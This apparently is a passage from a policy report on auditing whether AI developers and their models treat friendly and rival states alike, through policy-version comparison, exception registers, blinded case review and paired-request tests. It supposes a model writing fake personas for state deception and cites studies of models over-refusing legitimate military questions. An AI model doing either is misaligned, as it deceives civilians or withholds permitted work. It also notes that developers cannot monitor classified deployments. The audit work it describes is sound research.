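Anyone can check whether a developer treats states consistently in its published rules and in the answers its public models give. Contracts and enforcement decisions are private, so an auditor needs the cooperation of the developer, and sometimes of the government customer, to examine them.

### Comparing versions of the rules

An audit of the published rules starts with every dated version of a policy. The auditor compares each version with the one before, lists the changes that affect governments, armed forces, police or deception, and checks the list against the developer's description of the changes. Journalists at The Intercept and Bloomberg did this informally when they found deletions that OpenAI and Google had not mentioned.

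Old versions of usage policies are often easy to find. Anthropic still publishes its June 2024 policy, with a notice that a newer version has replaced it and a link to the previous version. But a company controls its own archive and could edit it, so an auditor also needs copies that someone else made. ConductAtlas had captured five versions of Anthropic's policy by 21 October 2026. It gives the latest version's capture time to the minute and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character would change the hash, so anyone with the file can check that nobody has altered it since capture.

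The copies are more useful than the summaries ConductAtlas publishes with them. A language model writes the summaries and, according to the site, no person reads them. The summary of Anthropic's November 2026 revision lists provisions on weapons development as new, although Anthropic had already banned designing weapons in June 2024. It doesn't mention that Anthropic dropped the words "without consent or legal right" from its ban on fake personas, an edit that matters more for an audit of state deception.

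The auditor should also test each distinction between countries against the reason the developer gives for it. For Meta's Llama list, the auditor would identify every state that fits the phrase "key US democratic allies" and ask Meta why it left some of them out. Meta may have a good reason for omitting Poland, such as a lack of interest from the Polish government. But until Meta publishes that reason, nobody can check whether it applied the same reason to South Korea.

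### Disclosing the exceptions

Developers could open their government contracts to some scrutiny by keeping a public register of exceptions. Each entry would list the customer's country and type of agency, the public rule the contract relaxes, the safeguards that replace it, and the date. The Pentagon's entry for January 2026 would have included an exception for offensive cyber operations, which became public only through a lawsuit.

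The register would need to list refusals as well as approvals. An outsider who sees only that a French intelligence service got an exception can't compare that decision with any other. If the register also shows that an Emirati service was refused, the outsider can ask which safeguard the Emirates lacked.

Some agencies would object even to this much disclosure, in which case auditors with security clearances could read the contracts. They would take a year's requests for exceptions, remove the customers' names, and decide each request under the published criteria before looking at the developer's decision. Their public report could consist of a few numbers, for instance that they disagreed with the developer on 4 of 30 requests and that all 4 came from US allies. This would work only if the developer kept written reasons for its decisions, which Anthropic's usage policy doesn't require.

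Legislators could also review the contracts, but very few of them are told about the most secret programmes. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, notes that the defence secretary can waive normal reporting for some special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive technology. Only four people on each defence and intelligence committee then receive the information: the chair, the senior opposition member, the staff director and a security manager. A group that small could learn of an exception but would struggle to compare several developers' terms.

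Patell and Guest suggest banning such waivers for weapons programmes derived from AI. They also propose that the government document how it uses models, limit access to versions with their built-in guarantees removed, and monitor and audit those versions. They have in mind guarantees to respect other states' sovereignty, but the same procedure would suit a ban on deceiving foreign civilians.

### Judging enforcement cases again

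To judge leniency, an outside auditor would need to see every case the developer's investigators opened in a given period, including those they closed without action, and not just the published threat reports. The auditor would draw a sample, replace the names of states, agencies and places with neutral labels, and give the files to judges who don't know what the developer did in each case. The judges would decide whether each account broke the rules and what penalty it deserved.

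Suppose the sample has 40 cases linked to friendly states and 40 linked to rivals, and the judges would ban 30 accounts in each group. If the developer banned 29 of the 30 rival accounts but only 18 of the 30 friendly ones, it was probably lenient towards friendly states. The developer would have to explain the difference, and might be able to, for example with evidence missing from the auditor's files.

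The result also depends on how well the judges agree. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had two people classify a sample of 480 answers from language models in a blinded check. Their agreement score was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Judges of influence operations would probably agree less, because it is harder to decide whether a campaign is deceptive than whether a model has refused a request.

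Removing the names may not hide the state. The Emirati campaign described in Anthropic's 2026 report attacked critics of the Emirates' conduct in Sudan, and anyone who follows the region could guess the sponsor from that. The auditor should therefore ask the judges to guess the state after they have decided, and treat the blinding as failed if they are usually right.

This procedure can reveal lenient decisions but not lenient detection, because investigators open no file on operations they don't notice. To test detection, an auditor could run harmless imitation campaigns without publishing the posts, with the agreement of the developer's management but without its investigators' knowledge. The campaigns would differ only in their apparent sponsor, and the auditor would record how long each account lasted. The auditor also needs direct access to the developer's case records, because a list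 prepared for the audit could leave out embarrassing cases.

### Testing a model with paired requests

A researcher can test a model by writing each request twice and changing only the sponsoring state. One version might ask, on behalf of the British foreign ministry, for ten comments by invented local parents who oppose a new port. The other would name the Russian foreign ministry. The set should also include legitimate requests, such as a signed article by an embassy, because a model could be inconsistent by refusing these for rival states as well as by helping allied states deceive people.

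Here is an invented result for 400 pairs.

| | Refused for the friendly state | Answered for the friendly state |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused for the rival** | 100 | 60 |
| **Answered for the rival** | 20 | 220 |

The model refused the rival 160 times (40%) and the friendly state 120 times (30%), a gap of 10 percentage points. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 80 pairs where the two answers differed. If the state made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, with 40 refusals on each side. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

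(60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 1,600 ÷ 80 = 20

Researchers conventionally treat a value above 3.84 as unlikely to be due to chance, because chance would exceed that only one time in twenty. Chance alone would produce a value of 20 or more less than once in 100,000 tests.

The number of pairs matters a great deal. With 40 pairs, of which 6 were refused only for the rival and 2 only for the friendly state, the gap would still be 10 points, but the statistic would be 16 ÷ 8 = 2, which chance could easily produce. Small gaps need very large tests, and the biggest difference PowerBench found between the US and Chinese blocs was only 1.7 points. If a fifth of the pairs got different answers, as in the example, a researcher would need about 2,700 pairs for a gap of that size just to reach the threshold.

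A high value shows that the state's name changed the answers, but not why. Whatever the cause, nothing in the developers' published deception clauses would justify a gap on requests for fake personas.

The two versions of a request must match closely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) applied McNemar's test to the same prompts with and without a prefix invoking a supreme court. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 13% of German prompts about violence without the prefix and 54% with it. Mentioning an official body can therefore raise refusals by itself. If one request came from "the Russian military" and the other from "a British official", a difference in refusals might come from the word "military" rather than the country.

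Researchers also have to keep refusals in their data, which many audits of bias discard before scoring the answers. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 prompts about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models refused none. Software that searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals with a curly one, which reduced the ratio of North Korean to American refusals in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15.

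A researcher may also lose their account partway through the test, because asking for fake personas breaks the developers' rules no matter who asks. The developer can give permission in advance, but it would then know which account is running the test and could treat it more carefully.

### What experiments have found

Liu and colleagues have come closest to this design. They wrote 72 requests from citizens who wanted help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government.

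| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% refused | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the United States | 22.9% refused | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A country's name can therefore change a model's answer a great deal, in American models as well as Chinese ones. It is less clear whether the American gap is favouritism. A model might decline to help with a petition in Shanghai because the organiser could get into trouble, and the experiment can't show whether that is the reason. Liu and colleagues varied where the activity took place, whereas an audit of state deception would vary who was behind it.

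They then repeated the test on the Chinese-developed models in Chinese. The gap between requests about China and requests about the foreign country shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models deflected 23% of the political requests, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap again, though not to its size in English. An audit could therefore miss much of the unequal treatment if it counts only outright refusals, and miss how that treatment varies by language if it uses only English.

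*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) compared how models handled content belonging to different countries and reached a different conclusion. Models that complied often for one country complied at similar rates for others, and the paper concludes that "refusal distributions do not differ across countries". This doesn't rule out the effect Liu and colleagues found, because similar overall rates can hide differences that appear when researchers change one detail of a request. But it is a good reason not to assume that every model has such a bias.

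On military questions, even the direction of the difference between states depends on what researchers ask. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) varied which state was making the decision in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Eight models answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The results did not divide neatly between Western and other states, since France's results were close to Russia's.

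An earlier benchmark from the same lead researchers, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way. It tested seven older models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An auditor who ran only one of these benchmarks could easily overgeneralise about which states the models favour.

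An auditor should run each request several times, because in the nuclear study all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The repetitions should count as one case, since counting them separately would exaggerate the sample size. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a difference between states isn't necessarily a bias. In a small sample of answers that they read closely, a quarter of those advising China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. That pledge is a relevant difference between states in a question about nuclear strategy, but it would be much harder to find a relevant difference in a request for fake parents.

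Some models refuse military requests so often that a paired test would reveal little. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. Of 31 public models, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions (66.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano the fewest (1.5%). An Amazon model refused 98.2%.

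The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if public models look unhelpful. The veterans also chose questions that were likely to trigger refusals, so soldiers probably meet fewer refusals in ordinary work. The range of refusal rates still matters for an audit, because an auditor needs requests that the model answers some of the time. GPT-5 Nano would show almost no favouritism on these questions because it would refuse them for both states.

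None of these experiments varied the sponsor of a covert influence campaign. They show that the method works and that country effects can be large, but not whether any model is more likely to deceive people for a friendly state.

### What Anthropic can see of military use

Classified networks are the main obstacle to auditing consistency. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot read Claude Gov's risk scores or see the prompts, so it relies on the contract alone to limit the Pentagon's use. If a military unit used Claude Gov for a covert campaign, Anthropic's investigators would not have the evidence to open a case, so an outside judge would have no file to review. Anthropic could therefore treat all the customers it can monitor alike while the US military did things that would get other customers banned.

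Paired requests are more feasible. An auditor could test Claude Gov before delivery. A deployed model doesn't change, so the results would apply to the delivered copy, except where a platform such as Palantir's adds instructions or tools that affect its behavior. The Pentagon and the cloud companies could add a few hundred pairs to their existing tests at little cost.

Auditors have little reason to test Claude Gov by changing which government sponsors a request, because the Pentagon wants a model that helps the United States and not Russia. Keeping the United States as the sponsor and changing the target would be more informative. If Claude Gov wrote fake local comments for an audience in Iran but refused to write them for one in the Philippines, it would be protecting only the civilians of a U.S. ally, although Anthropic's public rule protects civilians in both countries.

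Anthropic could also ask for the risk scores in a form that doesn't reveal any operation, such as a monthly count of prompts that score above a certain level. A sudden rise in the count would give the company a reason to ask questions, which it now has only if someone tells it about a problem. The rise would not prove a breach, because classifiers make mistakes.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that the state should have these controls. They worry that a supplier's rules can shape military decisions from inside the model, and that an officer may not be able to work out why the model refused or changed an answer. In their design, the military owns the limits on use and logs the model version, the prompts, the rules that took effect and any human intervention.

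This is a reasonable demand from a military that has to answer for its own operations. It need not prevent an audit, because the proposed log contains exactly what an auditor would want to read. A state-owned log would be a weak check only if nobody outside the chain of command could see it.

### Who could do the checking

OpenAI has the best view of its own military customer, through its classifiers and security-cleared staff. If the arrangement works as described, the staff could notice a request for fake personas as it happened. But checking consistency would require comparing the Pentagon with, say, the French or Emirati government. The staff also work for a company that wants to keep the contract, and they can't freely publish what they learn on a classified system.

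OpenAI also expected the Pentagon to convene a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and officials. OpenAI described the group as a forum for dialogue, so it would not conduct audits, but its members could agree on a common format for logs.

The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, can demand records that no supplier can see, possibly including the prompts and risk scores from Claude Gov. By law, the defense secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, though Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with those of many other departments. The office mainly checks whether officials follow the law, department policy and their contracts, and a deceptive campaign abroad might comply with all three under a contract for "any lawful use".

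METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has shown what an outsider can learn from a developer's confidential evidence. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

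A similar review of enforcement files could find leniency that doesn't appear in threat reports. But Anthropic controls what such a reviewer can publish. When METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also can't obtain records of military use if a company doesn't have them.

The newest candidates for auditing consistency are the outside auditors that six companies have promised the White House. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire the auditors by the end of the month. The agreement sets deadlines for a September accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor,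 calls "nonbinding". *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing the date.

The auditors' announced task does not include government use. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes their job only in the words quoted in its title, and reports that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The companies also plan to publish a roadmap for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师*, 2026). An auditor could read "model safety" broadly enough to include paired requests. Including government contracts or the enforcement of usage policies would require a much broader reading, which no public commitment obliges a company to accept.

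The White House also has a conflict of interest. Faisal reports that Jay Clayton chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines. As director of national intelligence, Clayton also oversees agencies that are among the customers such an audit would examine. The accord also leaves out four of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection.

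| Who checks | What they could detect | Who could block them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | Changes to published rules; favouritism in public models | The developer, by closing their accounts |
| OpenAI's cleared staff | Banned requests in the Pentagon's cloud deployment | The government, by withdrawing clearances; OpenAI, as their employer |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Officials who break the law, department policy or a contract | The defense secretary; the president, by dismissal |
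| METR or a similar evaluator | Uneven exceptions and enforcement, if it gets the files | The developer, by limiting access or redacting findings |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Favouritism in models, if they test for it; contracts and enforcement only if their terms include them | The company that hires them; the government, for classified work |

Without waiting for the White House, any of the six companies could widen its audit to include its enforcement files, its list of government exceptions and a paired test of each model it supplies to governments. It could share the enforcement files for ordinary accounts without any government's permission. For classified contracts, it would need auditors with the right clearances and the agency's consent, and a refusal by the agency would be worth reporting.
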